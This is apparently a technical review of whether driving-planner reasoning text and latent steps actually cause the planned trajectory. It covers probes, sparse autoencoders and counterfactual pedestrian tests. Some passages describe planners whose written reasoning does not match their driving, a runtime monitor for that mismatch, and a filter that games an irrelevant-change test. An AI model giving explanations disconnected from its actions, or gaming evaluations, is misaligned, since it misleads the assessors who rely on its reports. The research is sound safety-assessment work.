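The direction test works for sharp turns but can misjudge small corrections. Alpamayo's fixed list of decisions includes the in-lane nudge, which NVIDIA defines as a temporary offset that doesn't cross a lane line. A car can nudge left around a cyclist and be back in the middle of its lane before the 6.4 seconds are over.

Bends add a larger error, assuming that the test measures left and right from the car's starting direction. At 15 m/s, the car covers 96 metres in 6.4 seconds. If it follows a gentle right-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres, it ends up 9 metres to the right of its original heading. If the planner writes that it will nudge left and does so by half a metre, the car still ends up on the right, and the test records a contradiction. If bends scatter the endpoints by around 5 metres, the difference between the medians of two groups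 of about 80 scenes is uncertain by about a metre, which is more than most nudges.

AutoVLA's test was probably easier. On the same dataset, its reasoning gave a direction in fewer than half as many scenes as Alpamayo-1.5's did, and the 7-metre gap on DriveLM suggests that many of those directions were for real turns. So the result of 71 out of 155 doesn't establish that Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory contradicted its reasoning in the other 84 scenes. Measuring the largest offset from the centre of the lane, separately for nudges, lane changes and turns, would show how many of those 84 are real contradictions.

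#### Do the studies conflict?

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave Alpamayo-1.5 several mutually inconsistent explanations of one scene and got the same trajectory each time. A single scene is weak evidence against *VLADriveBench*'s averages over hundreds, but it does show that the text can be irrelevant in some situations even if it matters in others. The study is more informative about ORION, which it tested on 1,000 cases. Each case described in words a change to the scene that called for a different trajectory, and ORION's plan stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of them. This fits ORION's small response to edited text.

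The results for the two Alpamayo models are also consistent across studies. *VLADriveBench* found effects three to five times weaker in Alpamayo-R1 than in Alpamayo-1.5 and attributes the difference to RL. In Manalu and colleagues' tests, negating the decision shifted Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory six times as far as Alpamayo-R1's, though the difference was much smaller when the decision was rewritten. RL seems to have made the trajectory depend more on what the text means, and the evidence for this is clearest for speed. The endpoint test found no improvement for direction, but it could easily have missed one.

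### Can training tighten the link?

NVIDIA's agreement reward is the simplest approach. Foutter and colleagues extend it with a critic called Pinocchio, which they trained to check five links: whether the description fits the scene, whether the justification follows from the description, whether the decision follows from the justification, and whether the trajectory fits both the decision and the justification. The planner's reward increases with the probability the critic assigns to each link being consistent.

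On about 20,000 German scenes, the planner passed all five checks 61.4% of the time. Planners trained from the same starting point did so 27.7% of the time with imitation alone, 43.4% with RL on accuracy alone, and 57.5% with a reward modelled on NVIDIA's grading of the text. The planner's path was slightly farther from the human path, at 4.32 metres compared with 4.17 for RL on accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged this test and had also labelled the critic's training data, so part of the gain may reflect that model's particular judgement. On 100 examples, its judgements matched the majority of four human annotators for 87% to 95% of the links.

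The researchers also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 images. They counted a response as correct only if the text and the trajectory both reacted to the hazard and were consistent with each other. Their planner succeeded in 7.6% of scenes and Alpamayo-1.5 in 4.6%, which they report as a 1.6-fold improvement. That is about five scenes against three, too few to tell the planners apart.

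These methods all still reward agreement between text and trajectory, and a planner can earn the reward by adapting its text to a trajectory it computes from the images. Rewarding causation requires interventions during training. Foutter and colleagues tried one version, in which they scored the text partly by what happened when they replaced it with stored text from other runs. The share of fully consistent cases stayed almost unchanged at 43.9%, although agreement checks can't show whether the trajectory came to depend more on the text. Song and colleagues propose training on deliberate conflicts, in which the written list of the car's state comes from another scene and the planner is penalized for following it.

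A designer could also ensure that the text causes the trajectory by giving the decoder only the text. But such a planner would probably drive badly, because Alpamayo's text runs to about 40 word fragments, far too few to describe the exact shape of a kerb or the positions of a dozen cars. A compromise would be to pass the choice of manoeuvre through the text and the geometry through the images. Researchers would still have to examine the network's internal activity to see whether information about the manoeuvre was also reaching the decoder through the images.

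Rewarding a planner for agreement between its reasoning and its driving may make it worse at causal reasoning. Chembu and colleagues put 7,285 questions about causes in driving scenes to 13 models. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9% correctly, below the 45.8% expected from random guessing, while Cosmos-Reason-2, a general model from the family it builds on, answered 70.6% correctly. They suspect that the agreement reward ties the text to common driving patterns and penalizes correct reasoning about unusual ones. That is possible, but their program counted answers it couldn't parse as wrong, which may explain the score below chance. Another planner, ReCogDrive, scored 8.7 points below its general counterpart even though its RL didn't update the language model, so RL can't be the whole explanation.

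Developers can also check whether a planner's text matches its trajectory while the car is driving. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) develops monitors that make this comparison for Alpamayo-1.5 and tests them on 150 text-trajectory pairs from simulated drives. Such a monitor could raise an alarm when the network writes that the car will stop but plans a trajectory that maintains its speed. It can't detect the error when the network misses a pedestrian, writes that the road is clear and drives on, because the text and trajectory agree.

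## What can be learned from the network's internal activity?

A planner's internal activity shows what information the network has available, and changing that activity shows what some of the information does. Researchers have found faults this way, such as one planner ignoring a camera, but they can't yet fully explain why a car braked. Most of their methods work on activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a network computes and passes to the next. Unlike written reasoning, activations are always part of the calculation that produces the trajectory, though the planner may not use all the information in them.

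### Readable outputs and attention maps

Intermediate outputs that developers designed for people to read are the easiest to inspect. *SparseDrive* (2024) describes a planner that represents other road users and map elements as two groups of objects and uses both to compute the trajectory. DiffRefiner's overhead view and READ's risk map serve a similar purpose. If the car drives into a stopped truck, an engineer can check whether the truck appeared in the intermediate output. If it did, the fault probably lies in a later step.

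This check only works if the planner depends on the readable output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) describes a small planner called SMTS that can also output a depth map. The map helps during training, but the trajectory doesn't depend on it, so a truck in the right place on the map wouldn't show that the planner had taken the truck into account.

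Attention maps show how much weight the network gives to each part of the image in a particular calculation. A bright patch on the truck shows where the information came from, but not whether the network registered a stopped vehicle or just a large white surface. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which models attended to the right region and still answered wrongly. Heat maps that trace an output back to individual pixels have similar problems. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) warn that in one planner, GTRS, the design of the image network can produce high values in the centre of the picture that hide the real signal. Both kinds of map can suggest what to test next, but they are weak evidence of why the car did something.

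### Probes

A probe is a simple formula that estimates one chosen quantity from the activations. For example, a probe for whether a pedestrian is ahead computes w·x + b, where x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. A result above zero counts as a yes. Researchers fit w and b on scenes where they know the answer, then test the probe on new scenes.

Theodoridis and colleagues probed small vision-language models, because larger ones don't run on typical vehicle computers, using pairs of simulated images that differed in a single detail. The probes detected a pedestrian almost perfectly up to 20 metres away, but less well from 30 to 50 metres. They could identify which of a truck's indicators was on at 5 or 10 metres, but beyond that the network's image-processing part kept too little information. Even at 5 metres, probes of the final layers could hardly detect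 which way a pedestrian was walking. A model with extra training on driving scenes showed much the same pattern.

A successful probe shows that a network contains certain information, but not that the network uses it. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) probed robot models that take instructions and could identify the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy in each one. Yet when they told one of the models, π0.5, not to do a task, it still did the task in 29 of 30 trials.

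Adding a probe's weights to the activations can test whether the network uses the information the probe detects. When Theodoridis and colleagues pushed the activations towards "no person", a model that had described a person crossing the road left the person out. The edit also had an unintended effect, changing the stop sign in the description to a yield sign. These models only described images, but *Words in Motion* (2024) applies the same idea to networks that forecast vehicle movements, making the forecast vehicle go faster or slower.

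### Splitting activations into features

A probe can only answer a question that someone thought to ask. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need a question. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features:

z = the k largest values of W·x, with all other values and any negative ones set to 0

x̂ = z_1·d_1 + z_2·d_2 + … + z_m·d_m

Here x is the activation, W is a table of trained weights, z_i is the strength of feature i, d_i is that feature's direction, which is fixed after training, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts W and the directions to make x̂ as close to x as possible. Researchers then name a feature after looking at the scenes where it is strongest.

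To test the name, they change the strength from z_i to z_i′ and see what happens to the trajectory. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, add only the difference to the activation:

x′ = x + (z_i′ − z_i)·d_i

This keeps whatever part of x the SAE failed to reconstruct.

As an invented example, suppose the activation for the stopped truck has just three numbers, (1.7, 1.8, 0.8), and the SAE finds two active features:

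- Feature 1 has strength 2 and direction (0.8, 0.6, 0). It is strongest in scenes with a stopped vehicle ahead.
- Feature 2 has strength 1 and direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). It is strongest when the car is going fast.

Suppose also that the rest of the planner computes the braking, in m/s², as the first number plus half the second minus half the third.

| What the planner receives | Activation | Braking |
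|---|---|---|
| Original activation | (1.7, 1.8, 0.8) | 2.2 m/s² |
| SAE's reconstruction | (1.6, 1.8, 0.8) | 2.1 m/s² |
| Original with feature 1 suppressed | (0.1, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.0 m/s² |

If "stopped vehicle" is the right name for feature 1, suppressing the feature should make the car drive on towards the truck, as it does here, and strengthening it where there is no vehicle should make the car brake. With the feature suppressed, the car should still brake for a red light on an empty road. If it doesn't, "reason to stop" would be a better name.

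### Features in a small planner

Gagvani and colleagues built a planner called SMTS for their study. It uses one front camera. It combines the car's recent motion and a route instruction (left, right or straight) into a list of 384 numbers called the query, and four network blocks then add information from the image to the query. The planner then computes 50 five-second trajectories, and its scorer picks the one it predicts will be closest to the human path. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the query after each block. They mainly analysed the last SAE, which has 384 features, at most 24 of them active at a time.

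They grouped features that tended to be active in the same scenes and named the four resulting groups after the scenes that activated them most: slow straight driving (64 features), left turns (36), fast straight driving (34) and right turns (27). The most active group matched the route instruction in 98.3% of scenes. The instruction is one of the inputs to the query, which makes this match less impressive. When the researchers combined 9,000 images with different instructions and past motions, the instruction and motion alone accounted for 67% of the variation in the features. The image contributed to the other 33%, including 14% that came from the image alone.

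#### Editing the image and steering the features

To find features that respond to what appears in the camera images, the researchers had an image-editing model alter 615 scenes. It turned 193 green lights red and 95 red lights green, added 145 pedestrians and 46 stop signs, and made 136 other changes. In one example, a red light strongly shifted a few features and changed the plan from driving on to stopping. Some edits were faulty, including one that added a stop sign but also deleted parked cars.

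The researchers also strengthened features one at a time, each in the 64 scenes where it was naturally strongest. Strengthening feature 137, the best one for braking, increased braking in all 64 scenes, by 0.7 standard deviations on average. This feature belongs to the group named after fast straight driving, so a group's name may not describe what all its features do.

If the features that respond to red lights, stop signs and pedestrians cause the planner to stop, strengthening them should make the car brake. The effect was in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. The correlation was 0.172, so a feature's response to the edit explains only about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking. For curvature, the direction of a feature's effect when strengthened matched its natural association with curved paths for only 40% of features, so predictions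 based on these associations would be wrong more often than right.

#### Correcting the scorer

Finally, Gagvani and colleagues trained a small add-on that uses the SAE features to predict the scorer's errors and correct its choice among the 50 trajectories. They compared it with two similar add-ons:

| Input to the add-on | Reduction in ADE from the human path |
|---|---|
| SAE features | 3.44% |
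| Features from an encoder trained only for this task | 2.86% |
| Raw activations | 2.74% |

SMTS's ADE is 1.40 metres, so the add-on with SAE features brings the trajectory about 5 centimetres closer to the human path. With raw activations instead, the improvement is nearly 4 centimetres. This suggests that the features are slightly more convenient to work with, but it doesn't show that their names are right. All the tests were open-loop, so they don't show how the car would drive with the correction.

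#### How small is SMTS?

Judging by the published dimensions, SMTS's four blocks contain about 9 million weights, excluding the image network that feeds them. Manufacturers rarely publish the size of the networks in their cars, but Theodoridis and colleagues chose models with 2.1 to 3.75 billion parameters, which they considered small enough for vehicle hardware.

SMTS is also easier to study because everything the planner gets from the image passes through one query. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, the released version of Alpamayo-R1, has 27 blocks for images, 36 language layers and 36 layers in its trajectory decoder. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) removed about 3,000 objects, one at a time, from images of 210 street scenes and looked for traces of each removal at the language model's last position before the decoder. About 17% of the removals left a smaller trace there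 than the median removal but changed the trajectory's accuracy by more than the median. This is plausible because the decoder also has access to the stored results for every other position. Some of these effects may be noise. The model received only one still image from one camera, and when the researchers changed the random seed, only 40% of each scene's three most influential objects stayed in the top three.

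### Finding and suppressing harmful features

Motzkus and Bernhard studied two planners built for NAVSIM, GTRS and iPad. Both rate a set of candidate trajectories, and the researchers placed an SAE just before the scorer. GTRS has a separate output for each part of the driving score, such as collisions or traffic lights, which makes it possible to link features to particular judgements. They did this in three steps:

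1. Estimate every feature's effect on every output, by multiplying how steeply the output changes with the feature by how far the feature is from its average.
2. For the features with the largest estimates, set each one to its average and measure how much the output really changes.
3. Keep only the links that are strong compared with the strongest link to the same output.

Researchers found two likely faults. Removing the rear camera from the planner iPad didn't change its features, so iPad apparently doesn't use that camera. In GTRS, another planner, features that are active when a car is close ahead also affect the traffic-light output. In recorded traffic, a car just ahead often means a junction or a red light, so the network seems to have learned this correlation as a shortcut. A planner that relies on it might misjudge a red light where no cars are waiting, although the researchers didn't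 test this.

They then tried to improve GTRS without retraining it. They chose feature 177, which seemed to have a harmful influence on several outputs, and two features closely correlated with it, and set all three to zero:

| Measure (0 to 1, higher is better) | With SAE | With three features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Staying on the road | 0.746 | 0.875 |
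| Driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

GTRS scored 0.524 without an SAE, so the suppression more than offset the damage from adding the SAE. The changed planner drives more cautiously and makes less progress, as many planners do with TOAD.

The improvement doesn't show that the researchers understood the fault. They don't say what feature 177 stands for, and feature 58, which they single out for its influence on the traffic-light output, was not among the three they suppressed. They also report no comparison with suppressing three random features. That comparison would matter because the choice of SAE alone changed the score, which ranged from 0.418 to 0.552 across five SAEs of the same type with nothing suppressed.

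### Where these explanations go wrong

#### Wrong names

A feature can look meaningful without corresponding to anything the network uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on language models while keeping part of each SAE close to its random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on an automated test of how easy their features were to interpret, and normal SAEs scored 0.90. On artificial data with known features, three of four SAE types found only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth, which both driving studies used, found 43%, but all four mostly missed the rare features, which is a serious weakness for driving because rare situations matter so much there.

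The features an SAE learns also depend on its random starting values. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in these values, and only 30% of the features matched in one language model. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* that features do not always carry over to new kinds of data, although probes had the same problem. A feature that detects stopped vehicles in sunny cities may therefore fail in snow. The evidence from image models is more encouraging. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports valid and interpretable features.

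#### Behaviour spread over many features

The network may represent the same thing in several features. Motzkus and Bernhard found several features for a car ahead, which differed in how sensitive they were to its distance, type and colour. If an engineer suppresses one of them and the self-driving car still brakes, the others may be compensating. In the robot models that Grant and colleagues tested, suppressing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task.

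#### Errors in the reconstruction

In the invented example, the SAE's reconstruction was off by 0.1 in one number, and the braking fell by about 5%. The effect can be much worse in a real network. When Jin and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of the robot model OpenVLA with a reconstruction that captured 99.9% of their variation, the robot's success rate dropped from 68% to zero. OpenVLA picks each movement from a list of fixed steps, so a small error can make it pick the wrong one, and the errors add up. Another model, π0.5, still succeeded in more than 95% of trials with reconstructed activations. Anyone who uses an SAE to explain a planner should check that the car still drives the same way when the reconstruction replaces the original activations.

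#### One case or all cases

Feature 137 increased braking in all 64 test scenes. Even if those scenes had been a random sample, the feature could fail in nearly 5% of all scenes. They were the scenes where the feature was naturally strongest, so they provide little evidence about scenes where the network barely detects a truck. Ruling out failures across a whole range of inputs requires a mathematical proof.

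### What an assessor can use today

An assessor with access to the network can already use these methods to look for shortcuts and choose test scenes. The simplest check is to blank each camera in turn and see whether the activations or the trajectory change. If blanking the rear camera changes neither, the assessor can test lane changes with a fast car approaching from behind.

The link between a car ahead and the traffic-light output suggests other tests, such as a red light with an empty lane in front, a green light with a stopped car ahead, and a car ahead that runs a red light. Probe results can show how far away to place pedestrians or trucks with flashing indicators in tests. Engineers can also use features to search recorded drives, for example to find scenes where a stopped vehicle is present but the "stopped vehicle" feature is weak.

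In all these tests, the assessor judges what the car does, so the result is valid even if the feature's name is wrong. After retraining, the developer has to repeat the analysis, because feature 137 in the new network may be unrelated to braking.

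## Is trajectory refinement reasoning or opaque optimisation?

Most trajectory refinement is optimisation, but it isn't always opaque, and some methods compare alternatives in a way that could count as reasoning. What refinement is called matters less than what the planner responds to. In tests, six released planners rarely produced a plan that avoided a pedestrian in the car's path.

### Two questions in one

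The question comes from *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA survey of 130 methods. The survey counts step-by-step refinement of a trajectory as a form of reasoning, but warns that the refinement is hard to certify as "reasoning rather than opaque optimization" if people can't inspect it or link it causally to lower risk.

The question combines two distinctions: whether refinement works through causes and alternatives or only lowers a cost function, and whether people can inspect the process. ECO, the geometric smoother, only lowers a cost function, but anyone can read its formula and recompute its result. A network that predicts the outcomes of two manoeuvres as lists of numbers and picks the better manoeuvre may be reasoning, even though nobody can interpret those numbers.

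Optimisation and reasoning can also overlap. For example, a search does both when it compares what a pedestrian might do under each plan and picks the plan with the lowest risk. So showing that a method optimises something is no evidence that it doesn't reason.

### What counts as reasoning?

On one definition, reasoning consists of intermediate steps whose content affects the result. If a step represents a pedestrian behind a van, changing it to represent an empty road should change the plan. The best argument for this definition is that it excludes explanations that don't influence the trajectory, as well as a giant table of memorised scenes and answers. The strongest objection is that it is too broad, because every layer of a network affects the next. Tang and colleagues address this by counting only identifiable structures with an explicit role between observation and decision, and they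 exclude ordinary perception and prediction modules.

Others would say that a search over scored alternatives is reasoning. People also deliberate by comparing what would happen if they acted differently, and they don't always need words to do it. Xu and colleagues relate their search method, TOAD, to the way language models improve their answers through reasoning and search at run time. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) describes a more elaborate planner, MindDrive, in which one model proposes plans with predicted outcomes and another criticises their safety and comfort. The main objection is that the search only compares the scores it is given. If the scorer rated only smoothness, TOAD would run the same loop and ignore pedestrians. A defender can answer that people also reason from false beliefs, but then a search could count as reasoning without being safe.

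A more sceptical view is that only a planner's behaviour matters, not whether its refinement is called reasoning or optimisation. Two cars that do the same thing in every situation are equally safe, whatever happens inside them. *CARE Drive* (2026) takes a similar approach, evaluating whether a model's decisions respond to the reasons it receives. But nobody can observe every situation, so knowing how a planner works can still help predict its behaviour in situations that haven't been observed.

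### Four tests with a half-hidden pedestrian

Suppose a car is travelling at 8 m/s (29 km/h) towards a van parked at the kerb. A pedestrian is about to step out from behind the van, and only one shoulder and part of the head are visible. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 9.3 metres to stop from this speed, but only 4.6 metres from 5 m/s. A good plan therefore slows the car before it reaches the van.

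| Test | What the tester changes | What the plan should do |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant cause | Removes the pedestrian from the images | Become somewhat faster, but stay cautious because the van could hide someone else |
| Irrelevant change | Gives the van another colour | Stay the same |
| New combination | Replaces the van with a skip and the pedestrian with a child on a scooter, which the training data contain only separately | Slow down as before |
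| Content of the steps | Keeps the images, but replaces the planner's intermediate step with one from the same street without a pedestrian | Become less cautious |

A planner needs to pass the first two tests together, because one that ignores all pedestrians passes the second perfectly, and one that swerves at any change in the picture may seem to pass the first. For the fourth test, Tang and colleagues advise using only plausible replacements, because a network may react to implausible ones for reasons unrelated to their meaning.

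#### Removing the pedestrian and changing the light

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, ran versions of the first two tests on six planners, including DiffusionDrive, AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5. They edited real images to remove a pedestrian near the car's path or make the scene look like night. The car was standing still in many recordings, so they also gave the planners false speeds of 4 and 8 m/s.

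In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian would have left less than a metre of clearance to where the pedestrian actually went. When the pedestrian was included, only 15 of the plans (1.9%) avoided the pedestrian, meaning that they moved by at least half a metre on average and gained at least half a metre of clearance. The movement threshold wasn't demanding, since braking at a gentle 1 m/s² would move a 2.5-second plan by about a metre on average.

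The planners also did badly on the second test. Making the image look like night moved every planner's plans further, on average, than removing the pedestrian did. Lighting is somewhat relevant, since a careful driver may slow down in the dark, but DiffusionDrive's plans became 37% faster.

These were single open-loop plans, so the results don't show whether the car would have braked after replanning. The false speeds may also have conflicted with the motion visible to planners that receive several consecutive images. Still, the weak response to a person in the car's path is good evidence that these planners often don't use the most important cause in the scene.

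Developers can game the irrelevant-change test. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) describes a filter that hides every object it classifies as irrelevant before planning begins. If the tester deletes those same objects, the plan stays the same and the planner gets a perfect score, even if the filter has also hidden a relevant pedestrian. Testers can prevent this by choosing irrelevant objects based on their true positions, or by adding a new irrelevant object.

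#### Learning to slow down before the van

Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, built almost exactly the van scene. They took reconstructions of real streets and added a parked vehicle with a pedestrian stepping out from behind it. Each scene had a second version with the vehicle but no pedestrian. A rule-based driver showed the planners how to respond by slowing down before the vehicle in both versions and braking further only if someone appeared.

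After five rounds of training, ReCogDrive's collision-free rate rose from 0.39 to 0.77. Most of the improvement came from slowing down early. The measure of early slowing rose from 0.30 to 0.63, while the measure of extra braking after the pedestrian appeared rose only from 0.05 to 0.19. Slowing near a parked vehicle is sensible, but the planner still responded weakly to the pedestrian. The twins also contain the vehicle, so they can't show whether it triggers the early slowdown.

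When trained without the twins, ReCogDrive reached a collision-free rate of 0.94, but mostly by braking everywhere. Judged on collisions alone, it would have looked better than the version trained with twins, but its progress on streets with no pedestrian was 0.22, compared with 0.67 for that version.

On a test track, the trained planner safely passed a dummy pedestrian in four of five runs, and the original planner did so in one of five. The difference is encouraging, but five runs each are too few to rule out chance. A version with further closed-loop training did so in only two of five, despite doing better in simulation.

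A pedestrian who disappears completely behind the van is harder still. *BeyondSight* (Papais et al., 2026) shows a case in which the planner SparseDrive drops a road user from its description of the scene once another vehicle hides them, and then plans a path that crosses theirs. The paper's own planner keeps an estimate of the hidden road user's position and leaves more room.

#### New combinations of familiar hazards

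There is less evidence on new combinations. *ExceptionDrive* (2026) inserts hazards into real scenes and defines each case by the hazard's position, its conflict with the car and the acceptable responses. This is a better basis than unusual appearance, since a strange object on the pavement may need no response. A strict test would also check that the training data included each hazard but never the combination. The parked-vehicle study used streets that were new to the planners, but the combination of vehicle and pedestrian was already familiar.

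Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 rare situations, such as accidents, roadworks and bad weather, for *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*. They report that models with reasoning generalise better. Alpamayo 2 had the highest average score, 5.06, compared with 3.52 for the best planner without reasoning. But AutoVLA, which also writes reasoning, scored only 3.13. Scores between 3 and 5 correspond to ignoring the instruction or driving at the wrong speed, so even the best result was poor. The models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison can't show that reasoning made the difference.

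#### Changing the intermediate steps

Manalu and colleagues edited the text produced by trained planners and found that its influence on the trajectory varied greatly between models. Wagner and colleagues found that the trajectory failed to carry out at least one action stated in the text in 50% to 97% of scenarios, depending on the model. When they used a simple motion model to turn the stated actions into a trajectory, the result was usually better than the planner's own, which suggests that the text contained useful information the planner hadn't used.

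*Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) tests whether a planner benefits from the content of facts that a language model supplies about the scene. Its control changed the path in the same frames without using any facts. The planner did only 2.0 points better with the facts than with the control, and the margin of error included zero. By contrast, *AutoVLA-D* (2026) found that replacing the reasoning with meaningless pause markers made the trajectory harder for the model to predict, which suggests that the content carried some information.

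### NoRD, a planner without reasoning text

NoRD, short for "No Reasoning for Driving", is a driving VLA that outputs a trajectory without an explanation. Rawal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built it on the same kind of three-billion-parameter model as AutoVLA. NoRD receives three camera images and the car's past path, speed and acceleration. For every half second of the plan, it picks one motion from a list of 2,048.

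After imitation learning on 80,000 NAVSIM samples, the planner had a PDMS of only 76.7, more than 12 points behind planners with reasoning, which suggested at first that it needed reasoning text. GRPO, a standard RL method, raised this score to just 77.2. Rawal and colleagues traced the problem to how GRPO weighs the plans it compares. Much like SilentWAM's training, it subtracts the group's average score from a plan's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose eight plans for an empty road have an average of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 0.02. A plan that scores 0.94 gets a value of 1. At the van, suppose four plans hit the pedestrian and score 0, while the other four score 0.9. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.45, so a safe plan also gets a value of 1. GRPO thus treats avoiding a collision as no more important than a tiny improvement on an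 empty road.

A variant called Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so the two values become 0.02 and 0.45. With this change, NoRD's PDMS rose to 85.6. The improvement came from the better training rule, and the planner still wrote no reasoning.

NoRD still scored below AutoVLA (89.1) and ReCogDrive (89.6) on NAVSIM. On Waymo's test of rare situations, it scored 7.71, ahead of AutoVLA's 7.56. Poutine, another planner that writes reasoning, scored 7.99 but had 17 times as much training data. When the researchers used the true PDMS to pick the best of six plans per scene, NoRD reached 92.4 and AutoVLA 92.1. A car doesn't have the true score while driving, but the result shows that NoRD often generates good plans and lacks a way to select them.

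These results are strong evidence that a planner can get competitive scores without verbal reasoning, but, as Rawal and colleagues acknowledge, they don't show that such reasoning is useless. AutoVLA had more training data and 12 images instead of three, so it's unclear how much of its lead comes from verbal reasoning. *SAGE-Drive* (2026) makes a closer comparison by testing planning with and without explicit reasoning in the same 1,497 scenes. Reasoning helped in some scenes and hurt in others, with a small gain early in the trajectory and no lasting improvement.

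### Reasoning steps that aren't words

A planner that writes no text may still compute something like reasoning. In latent chain-of-thought, a network produces intermediate steps as lists of numbers and uses them to compute its output. *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that several such methods run five to ten times as fast as written reasoning.

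#### LCDrive

LCDrive, the planner that Tan, Chitta and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, developed, comes closest to comparing alternatives:

1. The network proposes one second of motion.
2. It predicts where nearby road users will be, relative to the car, during that second.
3. It repeats both steps until it has five seconds of motion and predictions.
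4. It produces a second sequence in the same way.
5. It uses both sequences to compute the final trajectory of 6.4 seconds.

At the van, one sequence might keep the car at the same speed and end with the pedestrian directly in front, while the other slows down and leaves a gap. But the training examples for step 2 come from recorded traffic, which the developers shift to match the car's proposed position, so the pedestrian walks the same way whatever the car does. These examples teach the network how the car's movement changes the gap, but not how the pedestrian would react.

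The table compares versions on recorded drives. Lower is better in every column:

| Reasoning | ADE | Collision within 5 seconds | Off the road within 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.76 m | 2.2% | 5.3% |
| Written | 1.65 m | 0.9% | 3.0% |
| Latent | 1.67 m | 1.6% | 3.5% |
| Latent, with RL | 1.63 m | 0.8% | 3.3% |

Latent reasoning steps clearly beat no reasoning, but the comparison with written reasoning is uneven because the text model had more than 100 times as much training data and only the latent model, LCDrive, had the extra RL. Tan and colleagues state that LCDrive has a lower ADE than the text model in every type of scenario, but their results show the text model ahead in nine of 15, including cut-ins and scenes with pedestrians or cyclists. LCDrive's overall lead depends heavily on general driving, which makes up 30% of the clips.

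#### Do latent steps do any work?

Developers can encourage a network to use its latent steps. *LaST-VLA* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains the steps to match the outputs of two other networks, one for three-dimensional geometry and one for video prediction. The first training phase blocks the direct route from the images to the trajectory, so all visual information has to pass through the latent steps. The second phase reopens that route, so the finished planner can bypass them. The planner reached a PDMS of 91.3, and it planned worse when the latent steps had no training targets of their own.

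*Think Densely, Act Sparsely* (2026) describes another planner, in which removing specialised latent steps lowered PDMS by 1.08 and the order of the steps also mattered. This suggests that the steps are useful during training or driving, but the fourth test is needed to show that a finished planner depends on their content. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) describes running that test either by altering the steps or by swapping them between inputs.

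Outside driving, the results have been discouraging. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) examines four models that answer questions about images and, for each one, finds a way to replace the latent steps with uninformative ones while keeping roughly the same accuracy. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) reports that making all latent steps identical hardly changed one model's answers. Driving models may differ, especially when their steps have detailed training targets, but an assessor shouldn't assume that latent steps do any reasoning just because the design includes them.

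Given NoRD and the latent planners, good driving probably doesn't require words. Words are still useful because people can read and check them. LCDrive's proposed motions are easy to turn into waypoints, but Tan and colleagues have no easy way to make its predictions readable.

### Where each method stands

| Method | Does it work through causes and alternatives? | What can people inspect? | What evidence is missing? |
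|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric smoothing (ECO) | No, its formula leaves out other road users | Everything | None for this question |
| Scorer-guided search (TOAD) | It compares alternatives, but only the scorer can bring in causes | All candidates and their ratings, but not the reasons for a rating | The scorer's ratings with and without the pedestrian |
| Diffusion refinement (DiffRefiner) | Unclear, as it redraws 20 plans without stating a cause | Plans before and after, but not the reason for a change | Tests of the refiner with the rough plans held fixed |
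| RL planners | Training compares alternatives, but the car may not | The reward, but not what the network learned from it | Paired scenes before and after RL, with the same sensors |
| Driving VLAs with text | The text names causes, but its influence varies | The text, but not the rest of the calculation | New combinations, and edits that call for another safe action |
| Latent chain-of-thought (LCDrive) | Its design compares alternatives | Proposed motions, but not predicted outcomes | Latent steps swapped between scenes |

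Some of the gaps would be easy to fill. To test TOAD's scorer, a researcher could take two fixed plans for the van scene, one fast and one slow, and rate both with and without the pedestrian. If the fast plan's rating doesn't fall when the pedestrian is there, the scorer isn't steering the search towards slowing down.

Yang and colleagues found that DiffusionDrive's RL-trained successor responded slightly more to pedestrians than the original, scoring 0.10 instead of 0.06 on a scale where human driving scored 0.57. Its plans also moved more when the pedestrian didn't matter. But the successor has a laser scanner as well as a camera, so RL may not be the cause of either difference.

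### What the label changes in practice

In a thoroughly tested scene, it matters very little whether trajectory refinement is reasoning or opaque optimisation. If the car passes the van safely in a thousand varied runs, those runs are the evidence of safety either way.

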